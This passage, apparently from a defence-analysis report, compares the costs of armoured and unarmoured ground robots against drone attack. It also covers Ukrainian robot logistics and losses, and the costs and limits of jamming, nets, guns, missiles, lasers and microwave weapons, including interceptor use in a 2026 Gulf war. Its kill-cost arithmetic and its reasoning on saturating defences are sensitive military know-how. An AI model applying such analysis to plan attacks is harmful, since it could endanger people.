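The Army soon began looking for one, and in August 2025 it asked companies about an Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle. Breaking Defense obtained the request, and its article *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025) reports a price cap of $650,000. A public notice from the Army Contracting Command confirms that the Army planned the request but directs companies to an industry consortium for the document, so this report relies on Breaking Defense for the price cap.

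The new robot was to carry a tonne, drive at about 55 km/h on roads and 40 km/h off them, and travel at least 225 km. The reported requirements do not mention armour. The Army has since moved further towards simple machines. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Army's work on ground autonomy now concentrates on breaching obstacles, carrying supplies and firing weapons at a distance. At an Army trade show in October 2026, many companies offered flat, wheeled robots, nicknamed "skateboards", on which soldiers could mount different equipment. Cazalet (2026) suggests in *AUSA 2026* that cost was probably one reason for the change from tracks to wheels.

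### Three robots compared

The $15,000 price used here for an unarmoured robot is an assumption. SOFX reports that Ukraine ordered 25,000 ground robots for the first half of 2026 but gives no unit price. At $15,000 each, the order would cost $375 million, compared with $75 billion at the price of an RCV.

The table is based on three assumptions: each drone costs $500, one drone in ten hits its target, and destroying a robot takes 12 hits if it is armoured and one if it is not. The $650,000 robot is counted as armoured, which favours the robot in the comparison.

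| Robot | Price | Cost of destroying it | Defender's loss for each dollar the attacker spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic Combat Vehicle | $3,000,000 | $60,000 | $50 |
| Its successor, at the price cap | $650,000 | $60,000 | About $11 |
| Unarmoured robot | $15,000 | $5,000 | $3 |

All three cost more to buy than to destroy, but the attacker's advantage is much smaller against the unarmoured robot. For the price of one RCV, an army could buy 200 unarmoured robots. Destroying them would take about 2,000 drones and cost $1 million, while destroying the RCV would take 120.

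The advantage over the two expensive robots does not depend much on the exact assumptions. This table gives the cost per kill with $500 drones for different hit rates and numbers of hits:

| Hits needed | 5% of drones hit | 10% hit | 20% hit | 43% hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $1,200 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $11,600 |
| 15 | $150,000 | $75,000 | $37,500 | $17,400 |
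| 30 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $75,000 | $34,900 |

Even if only one drone in 20 hits and the robot can withstand twice as many hits as the best tanks in RUSI's report, the attacker spends $300,000 to destroy it. That is less than half the price of the successor and a tenth of the price of an RCV. The attacker would have to use 1,300 drones to spend as much as the successor cost, or 6,000 to spend as much as the RCV cost. The unarmoured robot costs as much as only 30 drones, so if its defences let fewer than one drone in 30 hit, the attacker would spend more than the robot cost.

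### When armour is worth its price

These three robots differ in more than armour. The RCV's price also paid for speed, sensors and the ability to carry weapons, so the comparison shows that it was expensive to lose, but not that its armour was a waste. A fair test of armour would compare two robots that differ only in armour.

Suppose it takes one drone hit to destroy an unarmoured robot and 12 to destroy an armoured one. Armour then makes the robot 12 times as expensive to destroy. If it also makes the robot 12 times as expensive to buy, the defender loses as much for each dollar the attacker spends as it would without armour. On cost alone, therefore, armour is worth adding only if it multiplies the robot's price by less than 12.

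The drone's price and hit rate do not affect this limit if they are the same for both robots, because better or cheaper drones help an attacker equally against each.

For a $15,000 robot, the limit is $180,000. Adding $50,000 of armour would raise its price to $65,000, well below that limit. The armoured robot would cost a little over four times as much as the unarmoured one and be 12 times as expensive to destroy. The successor costs 43 times as much as the unarmoured robot and the RCV 200 times as much, so they would need to take 43 and 200 hits respectively to do as well as the unarmoured robot.

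Against today's attackers, armour can probably justify a price of at most 12 times that of the unarmoured robot. If the unarmoured robot usually needs two hits, armour makes it only six times as hard to destroy, and the limit falls to six times the price, or $90,000. The limit would also be six times the price if a heavy drone could destroy the armoured robot for $30,000, misses included, while an FPV still destroyed the unarmoured one for $5,000.

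Active protection, which detects an approaching weapon and destroys it just before impact, would help the armoured robot. If a system could stop eight drones before running out of ammunition, the attacker would need 20 drones instead of 12, and the cost per kill would rise from $60,000 to $100,000. By the same reasoning, the system is worth having if it adds less than two-thirds to the robot's price. Davis doubts that these systems will work so well against FPVs, because drones can hit the same spot repeatedly.

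Autonomy could help the attacker, but it would make each drone more expensive. If a small computer raised the hit rate from 10 to 30 percent, it would be worth buying as long as the drone, including the computer, cost less than $1,500. The evidence on lock-on conflicts, so it is hard to know whether crews would see that improvement against a moving vehicle. A computer that helps only after the pilot loses contact would raise the average hit rate by less.

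### Crews, time and repairs

The $500 price covers only the materials, not pilots, their training, the reconnaissance drones that find targets, batteries, vehicles and launch sites that the enemy may shell. Jajcay found that a quarter of the drones had faults that stopped them from taking off. Crews used some of these for spare parts, but writing them all off would raise the cost of a kill from $60,000 to $80,000. Davis adds that more drones currently require more people to maintain, load and update them.

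These costs would have to be very large for an attacker to spend as much on destroying an RCV as the robot is worth. At 120 sorties per kill, each sortie would have to cost $25,000 in total. For the $650,000 successor, each would have to cost about $5,400. An army that pays Ukrainian prices is unlikely to spend that much per sortie, but one that uses expensive drones and well-paid crews might.

Time is a bigger problem for the attacker than money. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike in good conditions, and at that rate one team would take 30 hours to launch 120 drones. More teams could share the work, but in busy sectors up to a dozen teams competed for a few radio frequencies, and some waited half an hour for a turn.

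A robot crossing the 15 km contested zone at 40 km/h, the off-road speed the Army wanted from the RCV's successor, needs about 23 minutes. Ten drone teams attacking it could launch about 15 drones in that time and, if one in ten hits, would score one or two hits. An armoured robot would probably get across. An unarmoured robot moving at 15 km/h would take an hour, face 40 drones and almost certainly fail to get across.

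The usual answer is to send more cheap robots. If ten set out together, those 40 drones would hit four on average, so six would get through and the defender would lose $60,000 worth of robots. An armoured robot that crossed with two dents would need only repairs, and after 11 such trips the avoided losses would cover its $650,000 price.

This possibility is the best argument for armour, and the cost-per-kill formula leaves it out by adding up hits as if nobody repaired the damage. The tank platoon RUSI described survived for a year because its soldiers repaired their tanks between operations. With repairs like these, the 12 hits would have to come in one trip.

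But that platoon had crews, who can free a jammed part or attach a tow cable, while a robot with a broken track is stuck until someone recovers it. Davis points out that light forces cannot move a heavy ground robot that breaks down, so an army needs recovery teams, which then have to enter the same zone. The attacker can keep sending drones at a stationary target, so 30 hours is no longer an obstacle. How well armour protects a robot may therefore depend more on how many hits immobilise the robot than on how many destroy it. RUSI's figure of 10 to 15 is for repairable damage to crewed vehicles, and that damage could still leave a vehicle unable to drive back.

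## What do ground robots do that flying drones cannot?

A ground robot can carry more than a flying drone because the ground holds it up. A quadcopter's motors must push air down hard enough to support the drone and its load for the whole flight, so every extra kilogram shortens the trip. A tracked robot uses power to move its load but almost none when it stops, so it can haul heavy cargo or wait in place for days. However, it is slow and has to get over or around obstacles on the ground.

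### Loads, waiting and firepower

Ground robots carry 150 to 200 kg, while heavy bomber drones carry 5 to 10 kg, according to Yurii Poritskyi, head of the Ukrainian robot maker DevDroid, in NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives*. On those figures, one robot trip would replace 15 to 40 flights. Poritskyi sells ground robots, but the Modern War Institute at West Point also reports loads of up to about 200 kg. The Murakha, a large model, can carry half a ton, according to Kuzio's *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2026). The 3rd Assault Brigade estimates that a soldier carries about 20 kg, according to Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade revolutionizes logistics* (2025).

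Ground robots can also carry explosives. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research group, the same brigade released footage in January 2026 of a robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines to a building where Russian troops were sheltering. An FPV drone could not carry anywhere near that weight.

Armed robots typically park for two or three days while a turret with a thermal camera sweeps the area. Software alerts the operator to heat or movement, so nobody has to watch the screen constantly. An FPV drone can also wait, by landing beside a road, but it can attack only once, while a robot's machine gun can keep firing. In one case that NV attributes to Ukraine's security service, a robot pinned down a Russian soldier for half an hour.

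Bad weather hampers ground robots less than flying drones. According to Poritskyi, whose company makes the robot involved, fog grounded the drones on one part of the front on 10 December 2025, and Russian soldiers tried to use the chance to move forward in an armoured carrier. A Ukrainian robot at the roadside opened fire and killed the driver, and the vehicle hit a tree. Poritskyi says later drone footage showed six or seven bodies around the wreck.

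Ground robots are much slower than drones, and they can fall into craters, hit mines or get stuck in Ukraine's heavy black soil. Tracked robots cope better with bad ground, but wheeled ones are faster on good ground, so no single design suits the whole front. In 2025 units avoided sending robots out in daylight because FPV pilots could easily see them, according to Small Wars Journal.

### Why driving is harder to automate than flying

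A drone can fly for kilometres on a set heading and altitude without recognising anything below it, because the air above the trees is nearly empty. A ground robot has to judge the next few metres constantly, and its cameras are close to the ground, where long grass can hide a trench and a puddle may be a few centimetres deep or a metre. A robot that drives into a ditch gets stuck, while a drone that drifts off course can usually correct itself. In The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026), Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, also attributes slow progress on ground robots to the obstacles they face.

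Even human operators find it hard to drive a ground robot by camera. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician, recalls for the Modern War Institute that he spent nearly 40 minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to switch between them. His team's missions failed most often because the operator lost contact with the robot when it was behind a building or in a ditch.

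Ukrainian drivers have the same problem over longer distances. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that many early robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, but supply routes now run for 15 to 20 km. Much of what follows also comes from Bidochko, who studies military robots at the European Policy Institute in Kyiv. Starlink made the longer routes possible, but since mid-2026 Russia has used dedicated jammers against its frequencies. If the video fails, the robot may stop on an exposed road.

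A robot that could drive itself would depend less on the link to its operator, and Ukraine has made some progress. In October 2026 the Khartiia corps sent a robot along a 20 km supply route, and it drove itself for all but 1.4 km, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). But another machine had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model of it. The robot then used its cameras to recognise obstacles and the edges of the road. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, adds that self-driving leaves the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones.

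This method suits supply runs, because a unit can use one scan for many trips. It is less useful for attacks across unscanned ground, and shelling can change a scanned road overnight. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous, and each additional robot still generally needs another operator.

Those operators spend a lot of their time driving. One Ukrainian soldier said his unit's TerMIT made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or almost five hours a trip. If every mission took that long, the missions Ukraine recorded in October 2026 would have needed about 150,000 hours of driving.

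### What Ukraine used them for in 2026

Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 100,000 missions between January and 20 August 2026. Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. They reached a record 31,398 in October (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*).

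These totals come from a system that gives units points for each successful mission, which they can exchange for equipment. Units therefore have a reason to report successes, and failed trips may not appear, so the totals can't be used to calculate a success rate. Between January and May, missions increased mainly because the number of units using robots rose from 117 to 230, while missions per unit stayed at a little over 60 a month.

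Ground robots are used mostly for haulage. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of their tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko. A year earlier, an officer in the ground forces put supply and evacuation at 47 percent of missions across the army. The 3rd Assault Brigade may not be typical, because it has a battalion devoted to ground robots.

The brigade also says that its robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. At 200 kg a trip, 300 tons takes 1,500 trips, while soldiers carrying 20 kg each would need 15,000. Those 1,500 trips would be a fifth of all the missions recorded in Ukraine that month. This is possible for a brigade that started early, but it suggests either that a few units ran a large share of the missions or that the brigade overcounts its cargo.

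### How many robots get through

A single rescue can require several robots. In the best-known case, a badly wounded Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days in autumn 2025. Mines, drones or small-arms fire destroyed the first six robots his comrades sent, according to Bidochko's *Drones Robots and New Cost of War* (2026). The seventh was damaged but completed the 64 km mission and brought him back alive.

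Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders sent a Bizon robot to fetch a casualty because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The robot drove about 12 km each way. An FPV drone hit it and it lost contact for a while, but the soldier survived. The trip took 12 hours, an average of 2 km/h, which is slower than walking and too slow for a wounded soldier who needs surgery within an hour or two.

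Reports of the usual loss rate vary widely. According to the Lowy Institute, one unnamed Ukrainian officer said that Russian drones and rough terrain stop robots from arriving four times out of five in some conditions, which it does not specify. Poritskyi says that a robot typically survives seven or eight trips, a loss rate of about one in eight, though some make 15 and others are lost on their first. The 5th Assault Brigade has also lost some robots on their first trip, while others have completed dozens of missions, according to razomua.media.

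All of these can be true on different roads. CEPA's *Ukraine's drone war comes down to earth* reports that the roads to the city of Kostyantynivka are littered with wrecked robots. The head of Tencore, another robot maker, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day.

An average of seven or eight trips per robot may be optimistic. Nationally, units recorded about 66,000 missions in the first half of 2026, fewer than three for each of the 25,000 robots ordered for those six months. The comparison is rough because many of the robots would have arrived late in the period or not at all, and some are designed to explode on their first mission.

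### What a completed delivery costs

Poritskyi says a typical robot costs $15,800 to $18,400, slightly more than the $15,000 assumed in the comparison with armoured robots. Simple models start at $5,000 to $6,000, and one with Starlink and large batteries costs around $20,000. He says an Estonian equivalent costs €200,000 to €300,000 and can work only in rear areas.

Suppose a robot costs $17,000 and four out of five are lost on the way. An army must then send five on average to complete one delivery, and loses four of them, worth $68,000. If the fifth is lost on the way back, the cost rises to $85,000.

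The general formula, for a robot of price P with a chance q of being lost on each round trip, is:

**cost per completed delivery = P × q / (1 − q)**

This assumes that a robot either delivers its load and returns or is lost with its load.

| Chance of loss per trip | Robots lost per delivery | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | $68,000 |
| 50% | 1 | $17,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 4 deliveries | $4,250 |
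| 12.5% (one in eight) | 1 in 7 deliveries | About $2,400 |

The last row is close to Poritskyi's own figure of $2,000 to $2,300 per mission. A delivery on the worst roads costs 28 times as much as one on an average road, and most of the saving comes from cutting the loss rate to below half. The cost falls if some disabled robots can be recovered. Poritskyi says a repaired robot can often make five to seven more trips.

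Besides the robot itself, the cost includes any lost cargo and the drivers and workshop that each brigade needs. Spare parts are a particular problem because Ukraine has about 270 manufacturers and 550 models, and one officer told The Strategist that even their nuts, bolts and power connectors differ.

### The people who would otherwise go

Bidochko argues that a robot should be compared with the people who would otherwise make the trip. Six robots were lost to rescue one soldier. Without them, his comrades would have had to send rescue teams over the same ground, perhaps repeatedly, and each failure could have left more people dead or wounded, a risk that a count of lost equipment leaves out.

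Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that many Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should have, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 km of front. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine builds its ground robots for the kill zone* reports that reaching a position can be more dangerous than holding it.

In the worked example, a 200 kg load would take ten soldiers carrying 20 kg each, so a $68,000 robot delivery costs $6,800 for each soldier's trip it replaces. If one soldier in 100 would have died on that trip, the army spends $680,000 for each life spared. If one in ten would have died, it spends $68,000. On an average road, where a delivery costs $2,400, the figure is only $24,000 even at a one-in-100 risk.

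Nobody has published the death rate for soldiers on these routes, and it may differ from the robots' loss rate. A soldier on foot can lie flat, walk through a wood or climb out of a crater, but also spends hours in the open. Bidochko cites cases of people having to walk as far as 25 km to reach or leave their positions.

The argument for using robots is weaker when no soldier would have made the trip otherwise. If a road is so dangerous that four out of five robots fail on it, a commander without robots might abandon the position at the end of it. Robots let the army keep the position, which may be worth the money, but they also keep soldiers there under fire. The argument is stronger for rescuing the wounded, because soldiers will often try to reach a wounded comrade whatever the risk.

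NC13, a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps that attacks with ground robots, advertises that it has saved 6,000 lives. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, explains in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) that this is the number of people whom robots replaced on missions. For example, destroying a dugout might have taken up to eight soldiers, but the unit sent two explosive robots instead. Most of the people replaced would presumably have survived, so the number of deaths avoided must be much lower.

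The Modern War Institute writes that robots have reduced Ukrainian casualties by up to 30 percent, a widely repeated figure. According to Bidochko, it comes from a 2024 General Staff model that forecast how much systematic use of robots could reduce casualties in the units they support. No published casualty count confirms it.

Russia's experience offers some indirect support for Bidochko's comparison. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses are forcing Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs instead (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). If so, people do make the trips when robots run out. But the Ukrainian General Staff's tally for the whole war was only 3,213 in late November. The larger number may include robots that were hit and later repaired.

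### Could a flying drone make the delivery?

Heavy flying drones, like soldiers on foot, are an alternative to ground robots for carrying supplies. Bidochko acknowledges that they already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions. They can fly over mines and craters, and two or three soldiers in a dugout do not need 200 kg of supplies every day.

Poritskyi prices a heavy drone at about $35,000. At 10 kg a flight, it needs 20 flights to move 200 kg, so it would have to survive about 290 flights to match the cost of a robot that delivers the same load for $2,400. Where robots cost $68,000 per delivery, it would have to survive only about ten. Heavy drones are therefore likely to be the better choice on routes where most robots fail, unless Russian FPV drones shoot them down just as quickly. None of these sources gives the number of flights a heavy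 drone survives, and official totals often combine the two kinds of machine, as does the National Guard's figure of almost 6,200 tonnes delivered, in Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* ("The National Guard delivered 6,200 tonnes of cargo using drones and ground robots").

A drone that lifts 10 kg cannot carry a wounded soldier or a generator. The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now do all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead. Evacuation is the strongest case for ground robots, because the only real alternatives are a stretcher team or a crewed vehicle.

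### Can an armed robot hold ground?

The Lowy Institute says that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings and to hold ground. One well-known case seems to contradict the claim about holding ground. In 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade held a position for 45 days with a single robot, a DevDroid armed with a 12.7 mm machine gun. According to Kuzio, the robot could detect Russian troops at night, and its fire suppressed their assaults.

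The story appears in many publications, but they all seem to describe this one robot, and the evidence comes from the brigade that used it. The robot also cannot have operated entirely alone. If its batteries lasted two or three days, as is typical for armed robots, it needed fresh ones at least 15 times. Either people or other machines went out to it, or it drove back and left the position empty for a while. The Modern War Institute also says it shielded Ukrainian infantry, so soldiers were nearby.

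The robot stopped Russian soldiers from crossing a piece of ground, which is a large part of holding it. Where 12 people are responsible for 10 km of front, a machine gun that can keep watch day and night can cover a gap that would otherwise be empty. But the robot could not repair its own track, dig a new shelter or search a cellar where someone might be hiding.

Buildings are even harder, because a robot has to climb stairs, open doors and tell a soldier from a civilian at close range. The robot with 12 anti-tank mines could only attack troops inside a building by blowing it up, which is no use to an army that wants to occupy the building or rescue someone from it.

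Ground robots have taken prisoners. Three Russian soldiers surrendered to one near Lyman in January 2026, and NC13 says it carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations with robots in nine months. But in November, Russian drones reportedly defeated 28 armed robots that Ukraine had sent against Russian lines near Lyman without soldiers (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). The first reports of that attack came from Russian sources (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*).

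## What else stops attack drones, and what does each defence cost?

Besides using interceptor drones, armies can stop attack drones by jamming their signals, hanging nets in their way, or using guns, missiles, lasers or microwaves. No single method works well against every kind of drone. A net that catches an FPV drone would barely slow a Shahed-type drone, which is many times heavier, and a Patriot missile is usually too expensive to fire at a quadcopter.

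### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone can't pick out its pilot's commands or the pilot loses the video feed. If the drone navigates by satellite, the jammer can drown out the navigation signal. It can also spoof the drone by sending a false signal that makes it miscalculate its position. Jamming uses only electricity, and one transmitter can affect every drone within range that receives on the same frequencies. A jammer small enough for a vehicle usually covers a few hundred metres at most, while larger ones reach several kilometres.

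Russian jamming brought down the drone in nearly a third of the FPV sorties Jajcay recorded. Jammers can also affect friendly drones, as his team found with Ukrainian jammers.

Attackers adapted to jamming mainly by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable and by using lock-on, which lets a drone finish its attack without a signal. Makers of long-range drones have also improved the drones' satellite navigation. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes wreckage found in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 that appeared to come from a Russian-made Geran-2 with a jam-resistant navigation system.

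Fibre-optic drones are also harder to detect, because they give off no radio signal. Siegel, writing for the military news site Warrior Maven, describes a 2025 exercise that exposed this weakness in American defences. Special operations troops flew fibre-optic drones and drones controlled over mobile phone networks against those defences. Some of the pilots were in Colorado while their drones struck targets in Florida.

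Jamming still makes attacks more expensive, because the attacker pays about $500 more for every fibre-optic drone, including those that never come within range of a jammer. An army that flies 1,000 fibre-optic drones instead of ordinary ones because of the threat of jamming spends about $500,000 more.

### Nets and cages

A net over a road tangles a drone's propellers or sets off its charge a few metres above the traffic. A cage of bars or mesh does the same closer to a vehicle. The distance helps because many anti-armour charges produce a narrow jet of metal that weakens as it travels through air. Nets and cages are cheap, and they work without power, a crew or warning of an attack.

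The best-documented success is in RUSI's report, where tanks survived repeated FPV hits while their crews kept replacing the added protection. Each explosion tears a hole that the next drone can use. Nets over roads have the same problem on a larger scale. A 10 m wide roof of netting over a 15 km supply route takes 150,000 square metres of net, not counting the sides, and soldiers have to mend it within reach of enemy drones. A cage also adds weight, which matters more to a small ground robot than to a tank because every kilogram of steel replaces a kilogram of cargo.

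### Guns that aim themselves

Soldiers find it hard to shoot a small drone because they must aim where it will be when the bullet arrives. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret aims automatically. Radar and cameras track the drone, and software estimates its speed, allows for wind and calculates where the bullet and drone will meet. A person still authorises the shot. According to a US Army paper that Siegel cites, the turret can engage targets flying at 200 to 800 km/h. Siegel puts the price at about $150,000 per turret.

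The turret's main limit is its reach. A heavy machine gun can hit a small aircraft at perhaps 1.5 km, which a Geran-2 covers in 30 seconds, and drones that fly high enough pass over it. If each turret covers 3 km, a 1,000 km line would need about 333 turrets and cost $50 million, about as much as 12 Patriot missiles. But an attacker could send a whole raid through one point in the line and face only one or two guns.

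Larger guns reach further. *Attrition's new rule* (Khan, 2026) reports that upgraded L-70 and Zu-23 anti-aircraft guns shot down more than 50 drones during India's conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. These guns can realistically hit a small drone only within a few kilometres, and the range of up to about 10 km that Khan gives is probably how far a shell can fly. A retired Indian officer told Khan that five or six guns should share one computer, so that a single operator could have each gun fire at a different drone.

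Ukraine also turned to guns to save missiles. At first it relied on Patriots and similar systems against Shaheds. An analyst told Middle East Eye that this was unsustainable and that Ukraine moved to cheaper weapons such as the Gepard, a Cold War anti-aircraft gun. Guns are harder to use in cities because rounds that miss the drone fall back to the ground. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 study of American missile stocks, notes that this restricts the American C-RAM, a radar-controlled rapid-fire gun.

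### Guided missiles

A guided missile corrects its course in flight, so it can hit targets at much longer range than a gun can. Each shot uses up the missile's motor, seeker and steering. The cheapest type widely used against drones is the APKWS, an unguided rocket with a laser seeker added. *The $13-to-$4-Million Ladder*, from the blog Live in the Future, puts its price at about $28,000. CSIS gives $447,000 for a Sidewinder, a short-range missile that fighter jets carry, and $1.03 million for the longer-range AIM-120. The latest Patriot missile costs about $4 million.

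Estimates of a Shahed-type drone's cost range from $4,000 to $100,000, and most American estimates are between $20,000 and $50,000. Of these missiles, only the guided rocket costs about as much as its target.

The largest test of missiles against such drones came in the Persian Gulf in 2026. By mid-March the Gulf states, with American help, had reported stopping at least 2,581 Iranian drones and 887 missiles, according to The Economist's *$6m fireworks* (2026). Aircraft stopped most of the drones. Helicopters used their guns, at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per kill, while fighters used guided rockets and Sidewinders, missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann explains in the podcast *Does the U.S. Have a Drone Defense Problem?* (Lapatina, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026). A fighter can fly hundreds of kilometres to meet a drone, whereas a Patriot battery protects the area within about 60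 km. The ground-based missiles dealt with drones that got past the aircraft.

Some drones got through and did serious damage. One killed at least six American service members in Kuwait, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon acknowledges tough quest to counter Iranian drones*. The crowded sky also endangered the defenders' own aircraft. CSIS reports that air defences in Kuwait mistook three American F-15E fighters for enemies and shot them down.

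### Lasers and microwaves

A laser weapon heats one spot on a drone until it burns through the skin or ruins something underneath. The beam has to stay on that spot for several seconds. Each shot uses only electricity, about $13 worth for Britain's DragonFire, according to Live in the Future. Israel's armed forces received the Iron Beam laser on 30 December 2025, and it intercepted Hezbollah rockets and drones in early 2026. Khan calls it the world's first operational high-power laser defence but does not say how many rockets and drones it shot down.

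A laser can hit only one drone at a time, so the number it can stop is limited by how long the drones are in range. Suppose a laser has a range of 3 km, which a group of Geran-2 drones flying at 180 km/h would cross in 60 seconds. If the laser needs 5 seconds for each drone, it can stop at most 60/5 = 12. If 20 arrive together, at least eight get through.

Twelve is also optimistic. If the laser needs one more second to turn to the next drone, the limit falls to ten. Jet-powered drones flying twice as fast would be within reach for only 30 seconds, so the laser could stop at most six, even if it turned instantly. Fog, rain and smoke weaken the beam, so the laser needs more time per drone or has a shorter reach.

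A laser is also expensive to install. Britain is paying $413 million to put DragonFire on four destroyers, or about $103 million a ship. A guided rocket costs $28,000, so each laser would have to destroy nearly 3,700 drones in place of rockets to recover its cost. That is more than half of the 6,663 drones that Russia sent against all of Ukraine in April 2026, so a laser makes financial sense only at a place that drones attack constantly.

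A high-power microwave weapon sends out a wide cone of radio energy. The energy creates currents in the wiring of every drone inside the cone and overloads their electronics at the same moment. A beam 10 degrees wide is about 175 m across at 1 km, while a laser's spot is centimetres wide. Microwaves also work against fibre-optic and self-steering drones, because they damage the circuits instead of blocking a signal.

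But spreading the energy shortens the range. At twice the distance, the same energy covers four times the area, so each drone receives a quarter as much. Shielding can protect a drone's electronics, and the beam can damage friendly equipment.

US Army colonel Bell (2022) suggested in *Countering Swarms* that microwaves might work better against swarms than other defences. Tests since then support this, though the evidence comes from sellers and buyers of the weapons. The American company Epirus said that its Leonidas weapon disabled 49 quadcopters at once at a demonstration in Indiana in August 2025. Earlier that year, the British defence ministry said that a similar weapon had stopped swarms in a trial, had a range of up to 1 km and cost about 10 pence a shot. Neither test was in combat, where the drones may be shielded or come from several directions.

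### The costs side by side

The ranges below are approximate, and reliable public prices for jammers and nets are scarce.

| Defence | Range | Cost per shot | Cost per system | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Hundreds of metres to several km | Electricity only | Thousands of dollars upwards | Fibre-optic and self-steering drones |
| Nets and cages | Only what they cover | Repairs | Low, but rises with the length of road | Holes, heavy drones |
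| Self-aiming machine gun | About 1.5 km | Tens to hundreds of dollars | $150,000 | Short reach, falling bullets |
| Guided rocket | About 5 km | $28,000 | Depends on the aircraft or launcher | Needs a laser pointed at the target |
| Patriot missile | About 60 km against aircraft | $4 million | About $1 billion per battery | Price and supply |
| Laser | A few km | About $13 | $103 million per ship | One target at a time, clear air |
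| Microwave weapon | About 1 km | Less than a dollar | About $17 million for a prototype | Short range |

The weapons in this table that are cheap to fire all have a short range. To protect a whole country with them, an army has to buy many systems or know where the drones are going. This is why armies still fire Patriot missiles at drones, although almost everyone agrees the missiles are too expensive for the job.

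### What happened to missile stocks in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran replied with more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, according to CSIS. Before the war, the United States had about 2,200 modern Patriot missiles and 452 THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles at longer range. By late July it had 759 to 827 Patriots, about 65 percent fewer, and 234 to 278 THAADs, according to CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026).

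The real figures are secret, so CSIS estimated them from budget documents and other public information. *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle*, by Winkie and Cohen, reports that three people with knowledge of recent Pentagon data told CNN the estimates were close to the government's own. The Pentagon's spokesman said the armed forces had everything they needed. A month later, an American defence official and a NATO official described the shortage of American interceptors in Europe as "beyond critical", according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026). Ukraine was urgently seeking more Patriots at the time, mainly to stop Russian ballistic missiles, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026).

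Drones probably caused only a small part of this shortage. The Economist estimated interceptor use in the Gulf up to mid-March from the numbers of drones and missiles stopped. Its lower estimate assumes two interceptors for each Iranian missile and one for every 20 drones:

887 × 2 + 2,581 / 20 ≈ 1,900 interceptors

In the lower estimate, drones account for about 130 of the interceptors used, or 7 percent. The higher estimate assumes three interceptors per missile and one for every ten drones, which gives a total of almost 3,000. Drones account for about 260 of those, or 9 percent. Both estimates count only successful interceptions, so the true numbers could be higher.

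Other reports suggest heavier use of interceptor missiles against drones. Air Force Times wrote early in the war that American and allied forces had stopped most of the drones "largely with the Patriot missile system". Militarnyi's *USA Used SM-6 Missiles to Shoot Down Shahed Drones* cites a report in The Times that the US Navy also fired SM-6s, expensive ship-launched missiles, at Shaheds. CSIS says the United States used such expensive missiles against drones only in rare cases, though the Gulf states may have done so more in the first days. Hoffmann calls the Patriot a last resort against drones. The account from CSIS and Hoffmann fits the numbers better, since the Gulf states would have needed more than 2,500 interceptors to fire just one at each drone they stopped.

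Still, 130 to 260 interceptors is a lot compared with production. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) cites a CSIS figure of 183 Patriots a year for the United States. In April CSIS had put total production at 600 a year, with about half going to allies, which would leave about 300 for the United States. If nearly all the interceptors fired at drones were Patriots, they used up roughly five to 17 months of American supply. Lockheed Martin plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030.

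French Rafale fighters in the United Arab Emirates fired more than 80 MICA missiles at Shahed-type drones in a few weeks, according to razomua.media's *France Shifts from Hunting "Shaheds" with €700K Missiles to 68mm Ammunition*. The missiles cost about €700,000 each, or about €56 million in total, and replacements take almost two years to arrive. A French parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale also raised concern about missiles running out. In April, France began developing a cheaper guided rocket to shoot down drones.

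### What to compare the price with

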